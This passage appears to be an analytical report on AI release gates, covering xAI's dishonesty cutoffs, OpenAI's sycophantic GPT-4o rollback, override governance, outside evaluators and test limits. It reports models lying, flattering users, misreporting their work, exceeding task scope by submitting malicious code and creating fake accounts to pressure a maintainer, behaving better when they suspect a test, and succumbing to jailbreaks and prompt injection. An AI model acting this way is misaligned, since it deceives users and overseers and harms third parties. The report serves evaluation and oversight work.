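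SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on August 12 and corrected several results five days later, including the one for MASK. The list of changes doesn't give the old figure or the reason for the correction. The corrected dishonesty rate is 1.90%, nearly three times that of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. The main results table in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) covers coding, engineering, office, legal and clinical work, but not honesty.

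### Which scores can be compared

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK, with an instruction to be honest |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK, with a reminder of the safety policy |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK, with no honesty instruction |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 21% with reasoning, 54% without | MASK, with an honesty instruction |
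| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK, with the prompt that customers got |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK, single agent only |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The four results for Grok 4 Fast are the easiest to compare, because only the mode or the instruction changed. With reasoning on, the honesty instruction reduced the rate by 26 points. Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 differ by 29 points, but a different system prompt might account for most of that gap, because the coding model's card mentions no honesty instruction. Differences of a few points between the other 2025 models are even weaker evidence about the models themselves.

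For a release cutoff, though, the relevant version is the one customers get. On that basis, Grok 4 Fast without reasoning and Grok Code Fast 1 were both clearly over 50%.

Nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the drop to 27% came from changes to the test. The April card compares that figure with 43% for Grok 4, the same result that model got on the original test, so xAI probably didn't retest it on the modified version.

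The fall from 27% to 0.67% is even harder to interpret. If Grok 4.5 contradicted its beliefs just as often as Grok 4.20, the new grading would have to classify about 97.5% of those contradictions as role-play. If it classified only half that way, the rate would be 13.5%, and a twentyfold improvement in the model would have to account for the rest of the drop. Both explanations fit the published figures. SpaceXAI could settle the question by running Grok 4.20 through the new test, but the Grok 4.5 card has no such result.

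SpaceXAI lists the rates for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 side by side, under the same test name. The cards don't give the number of questions, which affects how likely it is that the increase is due to chance. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time with 1,000 questions per model, but nearly 20% of the time with 300. The 0.67% rate can't come from a single run of 1,000 questions, since that would mean 6.7 lies, so either the test has a different number of questions or the rate is an average of several runs.

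### The cutoff for biology and chemistry

The two 2025 frameworks also required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. There is less evidence about this cutoff than about the one for MASK.

The three cards from August and September 2025 give no separate result for restricted queries. They report that the models answered about 0% of a broad set of criminal requests, some about weapons. xAI disclosed in November that an error had limited this test to English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning turned on and 5% with it off.

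The November card also gives figures for restricted biology and chemistry, but they measure the input filter, a separate model that screens requests. The filter missed 3% of the biology queries and none of the chemistry queries. When the prompts included an attack meant to get past it, it missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry queries. Grok can still refuse a request that the filter misses, so these figures are upper limits on the share of queries it would answer. Without an attack, both figures were below the 5% cutoff. To meet the cutoff on biology queries that included an attack, Grok would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of those the filter missed. The framework didn't specify whether the cutoff applied to attacks.

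In April 2026, xAI wrote only that the filter stopped "almost all" direct requests. After dropping the cutoff, the company published exact figures again. With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology queries and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry queries. Grok 4.6 refused all of them. These rates are below 5%, but they come from the Autointent-Bio and Autointent-Chem tests, which the cards don't connect with the SecureBio set. The rates also reflect the full set of safeguards, so they aren't comparable with the filter's November results.

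SpaceXAI also wrote that Grok 4.6's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the "safety thresholds" in its framework. The June framework gives no values for these capability thresholds, so outsiders can read the model's test scores but cannot check whether they fall below the limits.

### The dispute over the number

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the 50% cutoff "comically bad." It pointed out that xAI had exceeded the cutoff within about a week and hadn't directly acknowledged this. It also questioned why a coding agent should raise less concern about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

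The 50% cutoff was lax. In a September experiment, xAI lowered Grok 4 Fast's rate of lying to 21% with three extra sentences, so the model could have met a much stricter limit, at least with reasoning on. A 50% rate doesn't mean that a model lies in half of its ordinary conversations, because every MASK question puts it under pressure to lie.

MASK's connection to loss of control is also weak. xAI put the cutoff under that risk because it thought a tendency to deceive could make a model harder to control. In MASK, however, the pressure to lie often comes from the model's instructions. A sales agent that lies about tea because the tea company told it to is obeying the company, whereas loss of control involves a model deceiving or resisting the people in charge of it. A model could do well on MASK and still deceive or resist them. In its April audit, xAI ran a test closer to this risk, in which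 Grok 4.20 acted against the company's own interests in 4% of the scenarios, compared with 12% for Grok 4. None of the three frameworks sets a cutoff for that kind of test.

The change in grading is easier to defend. xAI defines lying as knowingly making a false statement that is meant to be taken as true. An actor playing a poisoner who swears the wine is safe isn't lying by that definition. If MASK counted many answers like this as lies, the old cutoff was partly a limit on role-play, and correcting the test made sense.

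But the new rule depends on whether the model treats the exchange as role-play, and the other person may not know that it is. The tea company's agent might be playing a role while a customer with diabetes believes what it says. MASK-Rectified might excuse that answer, depending on what the grader counts as obvious, and the cards contain no examples. SpaceXAI could publish a sample of the excused answers so that people can judge them.

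A narrow product can also justify a different cutoff, because the harm from a lie depends on who relies on it. Programmers rarely ask a coding model to sell products, but they need to know whether it ran the tests it says it ran. The Grok 4.5 card includes an internal test of this, which checks an agent's account of its work against the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, and the three other models scored between 38% and 65%, with higher scores meaning fewer false claims. An exemption from MASK would have been reasonable if xAI had written it into the framework beforehand and required a test like this one instead, but in August 2025 it did neither.

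Because xAI published its cutoff, any reader could find the violation by comparing two short documents. Readers can't check compliance with the June framework this way. Publishing the number also exposed xAI to criticism that a company with a private cutoff, or none, would have avoided. That gives other developers a reason to keep their cutoffs private.

### Why xAI dropped it

xAI didn't explain in the June framework why it removed the cutoff, and the rest of the public record doesn't show the reason. The timing looks convenient, since the change took effect eight days before a major launch. But the new framework follows the EU's Code of Practice much more closely than the old ones did, so xAI may have dropped the cutoff while rewriting the whole framework to fit the Code. It may also have lost confidence in a test that counted role-play as lying.

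Grok 4.5 would have easily passed the old cutoff on the regraded test. Its model card doesn't include a result under the original grading, and that result might have been far higher. Even a failing result wouldn't necessarily have delayed the launch, because xAI had already released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% while the cutoff was in force. None of the model cards describes a release that xAI held back because of the cutoff.

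## Who signs off and who can overrule the number

On a Wednesday, the camera company's assistant fails its test with 13 unfaithful answers out of 500, three more than the 2% cutoff allows. A new camera goes on sale that Friday, and the sales team has promised that the assistant will answer questions about it. Whether the company sticks to the cutoff now depends on who has the authority to release the assistant despite the result.

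### Blocks, vetoes, objections and outside pressure

| Power | In the camera company | Who grants it | Who can overrule it | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | The release software refuses any version above 2% | Whoever writes the software's rules | Anyone allowed to edit those rules | The result, the cutoff and every edit |
| Veto | The head of support must approve each version | The chief executive | The chief executive | The decision and the reasons |
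| Objection | A tester reports that the answers seem pushy | The tester's manager | Whoever makes the decision, by ignoring it | The objection and the reply |
| Outside pressure | A journalist publishes bad answers, or a customer sues | Usually nobody at the company | A court, or a contract that limits publication | A public report or a court file |

An automatic block does not stop an engineer who can change the cutoff from 2% to 3% in the settings file. A head of support who holds a veto is in a weak position to use it if they report to the person who promised customers a Friday launch. An objection cannot block a release by itself, but a written one makes it harder for the decision-maker to claim later that nobody gave a warning. Outsiders are the hardest for the company to overrule, though they usually find out about a fault only after the release.

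### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a company releasing a model despite an objection to its behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

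OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model at length before a launch, a step it calls a "vibe check." The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

Accounts differ on how clearly the team raised the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding, which would mean the company had the warning but no procedure that required anyone to respond to it.

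OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' impressions. It launched the update because users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Users may like a model because it flatters them, so their approval was not good evidence against the testers' concerns.

| Evidence before launch | Result for HH | What a flattering model would produce |
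|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Generally good | Much the same, since no release test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with users | Users liked it and returned more often | A good result, since many people enjoy praise |
| Expert testers | Some felt it was slightly off | Complaints about its tone |

The good scores mostly measured things other than what concerned the testers, so they were weak evidence against that concern, and the A/B result may even have supported it. But OpenAI treated the scores and the testers' impressions as conflicting evidence about the same question.

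OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One of its responses described a "soggy cereal cafe" as having potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

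The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. A company that relies on rollback should run the same tests on the version it plans to restore as on a new release.

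Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The HH update was live for only a few days, so it can't have caused all of these cases, but they show that a fault in tone can be as serious as the faults OpenAI's blocking tests already covered.

A missing test explains only part of the failure, because OpenAI's Model Behavior team had noticed the problem without one. A former leader of the company's dangerous-capability testing argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI didn't know the model was disobeying its goals because it hadn't run the right tests. That is true of the formal tests, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

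### Who approved it

Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, reported that outsiders still didn't know how OpenAI had approved the update, who was accountable for authorizing it, or what score it had needed for release. OpenAI had also published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

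In later reporting, Hill and Valentino-DeVries say Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and The Decoder attributes the approval to management. Neither identifies who made the final decision.

Turley's team already used the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This shows why the person responsible for growth should not be the only one who can decide whether a fault that users like is acceptable, though it doesn't show that Turley ignored the warning about HH.

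### The promise to block on behavior, and its record so far

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch, based on qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to explicitly approve model behavior for every launch and to announce even subtle updates, and it planned an early phase in which volunteers could try some models. Under these rules, the Model Behavior team's impression could have stopped HH. But OpenAI didn't specify in its promise how strong an impression had to be, who would judge it, or who could overrule that judgment.

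Later system cards don't clearly show that OpenAI uses sycophancy as a blocking evaluation. The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has headings for hallucination, deceiving users and conversations about mental health in its chapters on behavior, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another heading or without publishing the result. The model had to pass blocking evaluations before internal use, which OpenAI's *Safety Overview* also mentions. Those evaluations concern alignment, meaning whether the model does what people intend.

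There is better evidence that OpenAI now blocks releases over behavior in general. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

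Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, concluded that OpenAI had declined to ship a faulty product, not a model on the verge of going rogue.

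This is the opposite of the GPT-4o decision, since a more capable model stayed unreleased because of how it behaved. It doesn't quite test the 2025 promise, because test results supported the objection to GPT-6.1, while the objection to HH rested on people's impressions. No public case shows OpenAI stopping a launch on impressions alone.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the system card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. They were also easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to concern these unreported obstacles, not a blocked release.

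GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 were both less honest about their work than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect, yet OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 may have regressed much more, or OpenAI may have stopped it because it tended to act without permission. Outsiders would need the cutoffs and both models' results on the same tests to know whether OpenAI applied the same standard. Mowshowitz argues that even unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as the challenge grows.

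### Release authority at five large developers

Large AI developers' written rules about who may approve a release mostly concern severe risks. The table covers the policies that METR compared in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the risks as given in that comparison and the decision-makers as given in the companies' own policies.

| Company | Who makes the decision | Risks the policy covers |
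|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
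| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Meta | A leadership team | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |

Insiders make the release decision at all five companies. OpenAI's safety group can only advise on a release, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal role in approving it. The officer still works for the company, so the veto's independence depends on how independent the officer is.

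None of the five policies lists toxicity, unfaithful answers or flattery as a separate risk. Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation comes closest. Among the other companies in the comparison, Cohere includes insecure code and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA includes large-scale discrimination and manipulation. Developers can still block releases over ordinary behavior, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 and as Google DeepMind does with its child-safety thresholds. Those decisions come under other internal rules that outsiders know less about.

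OpenAI narrowed its severe-risk policy ten days before HH reached all users, removing mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before release. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception when language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher at another organization thought it was reasonable to handle such misuse through the terms of service, partly because manipulation is hard to test for before release. The old category probably wouldn't have caught HH, since a model can flatter its users without anyone trying to manipulate the public.

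Rules about severe risks have delayed model releases. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. At the time, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company was deciding for itself when to stop, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

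A developer also has more reason to wait when it can't undo the release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone would be able to download. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes research head Aidan Clark explaining, "This one can't be deprecated." HH was off the servers within days, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. The camera company's assistant is easy to withdraw, so a cautious override is less dangerous, though withdrawing the assistant doesn't help a customer who has already bought the wrong mount.

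### Overrides in product teams

Some overrides are sensible. Suppose the current assistant tells customers that a recalled battery is safe to charge, and the new version corrects that answer but fails the gate with 13 bad answers in 500. Blocking the new version leaves the old one running. If the 13 failures are mostly small errors about mounting brackets, the company should probably release the new version, unless it can fix the battery answer separately or take the assistant offline.

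Barking Iguana's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate* describes how to handle overrides of a failed gate, using an invented support assistant with 400 test questions. One named role may override the gate and must record the reason. The override expires after one release. The new version goes to a smaller share of customers than usual, for longer, and the team tightens the alarms that would trigger a rollback. Someone reviews the number of overrides every month.

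For the battery case, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | 13 unfaithful answers in 500, with 10 allowed |
| Who overrode it | The head of support |
| Reason | The live version calls a recalled battery safe, and the new one corrects this |
| Objections | An engineer wanted to patch the live version instead, which would take three days |
| Conditions | One customer in ten gets the new version, and staff read every answer about batteries |
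| Expiry | The next version must pass the gate or obtain a new override |

The expiry date keeps an emergency exception from becoming permanent. Without it, the team might argue next month that 2.6% is now the normal rate and that the next version only has to match it.

Barking Iguana treats two overrides a quarter as healthy and eleven as a sign that the cutoffs are wrong or the test questions no longer resemble real use. These are rules of thumb, and the right number depends on how often the gate blocks good versions. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% fails the strict gate, which allows four failures in 500 questions, about 56% of the time, so a team that releases monthly would have about seven false blocks a year. Overriding all seven might do no harm, but releases would then depend on the judgment of the person who signs the overrides rather than on the gate. With 2,000 questions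 and 29 allowed failures, the same team would have a false block about once in four years, and an override would be unusual enough for people to notice.

An override count also misses releases that nobody tested. In Barking Iguana's scenario, the team already had a working test but no obligation to run it. One change made the assistant guess at contract prices, and a customer found the error three days later. Another lowered faithfulness by six points, which the team noticed after two weeks. An override register would have recorded neither release. The company should compare its list of releases with its list of test runs and count any release without a run as a bypass.

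Companies rarely publish how often they override their release cutoffs, and there is no public record of overrides when the cutoff itself is unpublished, so there is little evidence of how common the practice is. At xAI, two of the first three models released under the 50% cutoff exceeded it in at least one mode, but three models from one company are too few to show an industry average.

A company can also use overrides to test its judgment. The person who overrides the gate could write down an expected failure rate, and staff could later label a random sample of live answers to check it. If overridden versions do as well as those that passed, the gate is probably too strict. If they produce twice as many failures, the company should make overrides harder to get.

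### What outsiders can do in late 2026

Several outside groups have gained more access this year. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organizations assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, each within an agreed scope. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

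The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord have until December 31 to do so. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the published terms give the auditors no power to halt a release.

| Outsider | Main power | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | See internal work and publish findings | No announced power to do so |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Examine agreed subjects and publish findings | No announced power to do so |
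| Auditors under the White House accord | Monitor model safety | No such power in the published terms |
| European Union | Inspect models, fine providers, restrict access to its market | Yes, within the EU |
| China's internet regulator | Test and approve chatbots | Yes, within China |
| Courts | Order remedies and award damages | Possibly, but usually after harm and a lawsuit |

The EU gained its powers in August 2026, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These powers are much stronger than an evaluator's right to publish, but the EU is unlikely to use them over a support assistant that gets 3% of its warranty answers wrong. The same article describes a US bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, which would help after a bad release regardless of who approved it.

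Evaluators who can publish but can't block a release still have some influence. If METR's staff saw a model fail a blocking test and the company release it anyway, they could tell the public, unless that fact was redacted. A company that expects this may fix the fault first. The threat is weaker when the report appears two months after launch, too late to prevent it. Outsiders would have more effect on release decisions if they saw the test results and the override record before release and could publish a short dissent on release day.

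Lawsuits are even slower. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Such cases can force a company to hand over internal messages, and the public may eventually learn from them who approved HH.

### Binding numbers or judgment

A binding cutoff is most useful when people least want to obey it. On Wednesday, everyone at the camera company can think of reasons to count the 13 failures as nine, which would be under the agreed limit of ten. An engineer who insists on the limit can point to the rule instead of having to persuade a sales team with a deadline. Outsiders can also check a number, which is how readers caught xAI.

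But a number covers only the fault it measures, so no cutoff for faithfulness or toxicity would have stopped HH. People can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. They can also tell a dangerous failure from a trivial one and recognize when the live version is worse than the one they are about to block.

Judgment is often wrong too, so it helps to estimate how much weight an objection deserves. Suppose 5% of a company's updates turn out badly enough to withdraw, and its testers object to 80% of those and to 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 updates they would object to 40 bad ones and 95 good ones. Most objections would be wrong, but an objection would still raise the chance that an update is bad from 5% to about 30%. Under the rule for blocking a single answer, the company should then delay the update if a bad release would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless delay,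 which is very likely for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

This supports taking objections seriously, but it is a weaker argument for giving everyone a veto. If five people can each stop a release, and each wrongly stops 5% of good ones independently, the company will block about 23% of its good releases. People with vetoes may also favor timid models, because they get more blame for a bad release than for a late one. After the GPT-6.1 decision, Jain said that a model has to stay within the limits of its task without becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle. A reviewer who looks only for overstepping would approve a model that gives up too early.

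xAI has moved from a published number toward an overall judgment, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to let judgment block what the numbers allowed. These changes are very different. Letting people add a block to a numeric gate gives a release another way to fail, whereas letting them replace the gate also gives it another way to pass. The camera company could let either the number or the head of support stop a release, and require someone with no stake in the launch date to sign any override. The cost is more false blocks, which it can reduce with larger tests and by limiting the veto to one or two people.

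In a company of twelve, the founder probably hired everyone, promised the launch date and can overrule anybody, so dividing up the roles won't bind the founder. Writing the cutoff into a contract with a large customer might, because the customer could refuse to pay if the company released a model that missed it.

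## What a pass says about safety

The camera company's assistant has passed its test. People found 12 unfaithful answers among 1,000, which puts the 95% upper bound just under the 2% cutoff, and the team tells the founder that the assistant is safe to release. To get from the count to that conclusion, the team has to believe five other things:

1. The score counts the fault that the company is worried about.
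2. The test questions resemble the ones customers will ask.
3. The assistant behaves the same way with customers as it does in the test.
4. The company can live with the failures that remain, including any that someone provokes on purpose.
5. Fewer of these failures means less harm.

The 95% figure covers none of this uncertainty, because it accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. If the team were 90% sure of each of the five beliefs, and the beliefs were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were true.

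### What a low score measures

A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Grok 4.20 had failure rates of 4% and 35% on the two sycophancy tests described earlier. On a third, xAI found that the model endorsed a user's delusions in 2% of scenarios. With a 5% cutoff, it would pass two of these tests and badly fail the other.

The results for harmful requests also differed by test. Grok 4.20 complied with about 0% of several thousand direct requests, but it cooperated with misuse in 14% of the longer chat scenarios that an auditing tool built to put the model under pressure. xAI calls both figures violation rates, so a reader who sees only one could misjudge the model.

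A model can also get a low score because it is unable to do the harmful thing being tested. Recent evidence comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 real internet access and a hacking exercise against a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

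Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then measured how common this was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read each model's reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping |
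|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both pass any cutoff on this test. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable route, such as a way to open an account. The rate rose in OpenAI's next two models in the table, and the researchers think growing capability may partly explain this. A team that sees a very low rate should check why the model stopped and rerun the test with the bad action made easy.

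A more capable model is usually more faithful because it reads the passages more carefully and invents less, even if nobody has done any safety work on it. Customers benefit whatever the cause, but the team shouldn't credit the improvement to its own repairs or assume that the model also behaves better in other respects.

### Test questions and real use

An assistant's failure rate can rise without any change to the assistant. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of routine questions and 8% of questions about which accessories fit which camera. If a tenth of the test questions are about accessories, the overall failure rate is 1.25%. If a new camera then goes on sale and accessories make up 30% of customers' questions, the rate rises to 2.75%.

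The company can correct for this by keeping a separate rate for each kind of question and weighting the rates by current traffic. But weighting can't help with a kind of use that the test left out. xAI's near-zero result came from requests in chat. On AgentHarm, where models are asked to use tools for explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 30%. A customer building an agent would have learned very little from the chat result.

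AISI's researchers found an even larger gap between answering questions and doing a task. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and edited the model's progress summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In the simulation, it still attacked in every run after sixteen edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

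Mythos 5 would have passed a gate made of direct questions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

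The six included GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had rates of 0%, 1% and 0.3% in the 100 exercises. In those exercises, the models started from a summary of failed attempts at the challenge itself, but the summary in the replay described an attack already under way, so these models didn't have to find a target or decide to begin. A long-running agent can end up in the same position if it continues from a summary of work that has already gone wrong. An average over exercises that start before any attack is weak evidence of how a model will behave in that case.

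The best way to check whether a test resembles real use is to compare its failure rate with the rate after release, which the company can measure by having people label a random sample of the assistant's live answers. If the failure rate was 1.2% in the test and is 3% in the live sample, the test questions were too easy or customers are asking about something new.

Outside evaluators also rely on what happens after release. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about faults that people notice quickly. It is much weaker evidence for the camera company, because a customer who gets a false answer about the warranty may not find out until the camera breaks.

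### Rare failures and people who keep trying

If a model gives 500 test answers with no failures, its failure rate could still be 0.6% by the rule of three. At a million answers a month, that would mean 6,000 failures. Whether this matters depends on what the failures are, and the worst ones may concern a subject the test hardly covers.

If one question in 200 is about battery safety, a random test of 1,000 questions contains about five of them. The company can instead write 500 battery questions and test those separately. If the assistant gets all of them right, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.6% for battery questions, or about 30 wrong battery answers per million questions overall. A random sample would need about 100,000 questions to give the same bound.

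Some failures are too rare even for this. Dam engineers have a similar problem when they need to estimate the size of a once-in-500-years flood from 80 years of records. They use extreme value theory, the study of how the largest value in a sample grows as the sample gets bigger. Testers can do the same if they estimate how likely each question is to produce a particular bad answer, instead of only noting whether it appeared. They can calculate chances far too small to observe if they have access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word.

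Here is an invented example for the answer "Yes, the recalled battery is safe to charge."

| Questions examined | Highest chance of the bad answer on any one question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

An ordinary test with one answer to each of the 10,000 questions would almost certainly have found nothing. According to the forecast, some customer will probably ask a question that the assistant gets wrong one time in ten. The forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that the million questions are of the same kind as the 10,000. It also covers only one exact sentence, while a model can give the same dangerous advice in hundreds of ways.

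None of these methods covers people who are trying to make the model fail. xAI tested Grok 4.20 with a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The violation rate was 1% for the single-agent version and 2% for the multi-agent version. But an attacker doesn't stop after one try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2% per attempt, the chance would be 87%.

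Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the risk lower or higher. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of attack attempts. In the first, every attack works 1% of the time. In the second, 1% of attacks work every time and the rest never do. An attacker needs about 100 tries to succeed once against either model. Against the second, though, the successful attack keeps working, and if the attacker posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed too. The developer's test would still show a 1% failure rate.

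A developer worried about attackers should therefore measure something other than the average rate, such as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 100 different attempts succeeds, or the hours skilled testers need to find an attack that works reliably. These numbers will look much worse than the average rate, but they are closer to what an attacker experiences.

Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that a model will read and follow them. On AgentDojo, which tests for this, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 33% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who planted five independent injections would get at least one through more than 85% of the time. The camera company's assistant has little exposure as long as it reads only the company's own help pages. If the team also lets it read customer reviews, anyone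 can give it instructions by posting a review, and its faithfulness score won't change.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If they behave better when a situation looks like a test, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

In AISI's table, every Claude model newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training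 or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The effect on a gate is easy to calculate if a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test:

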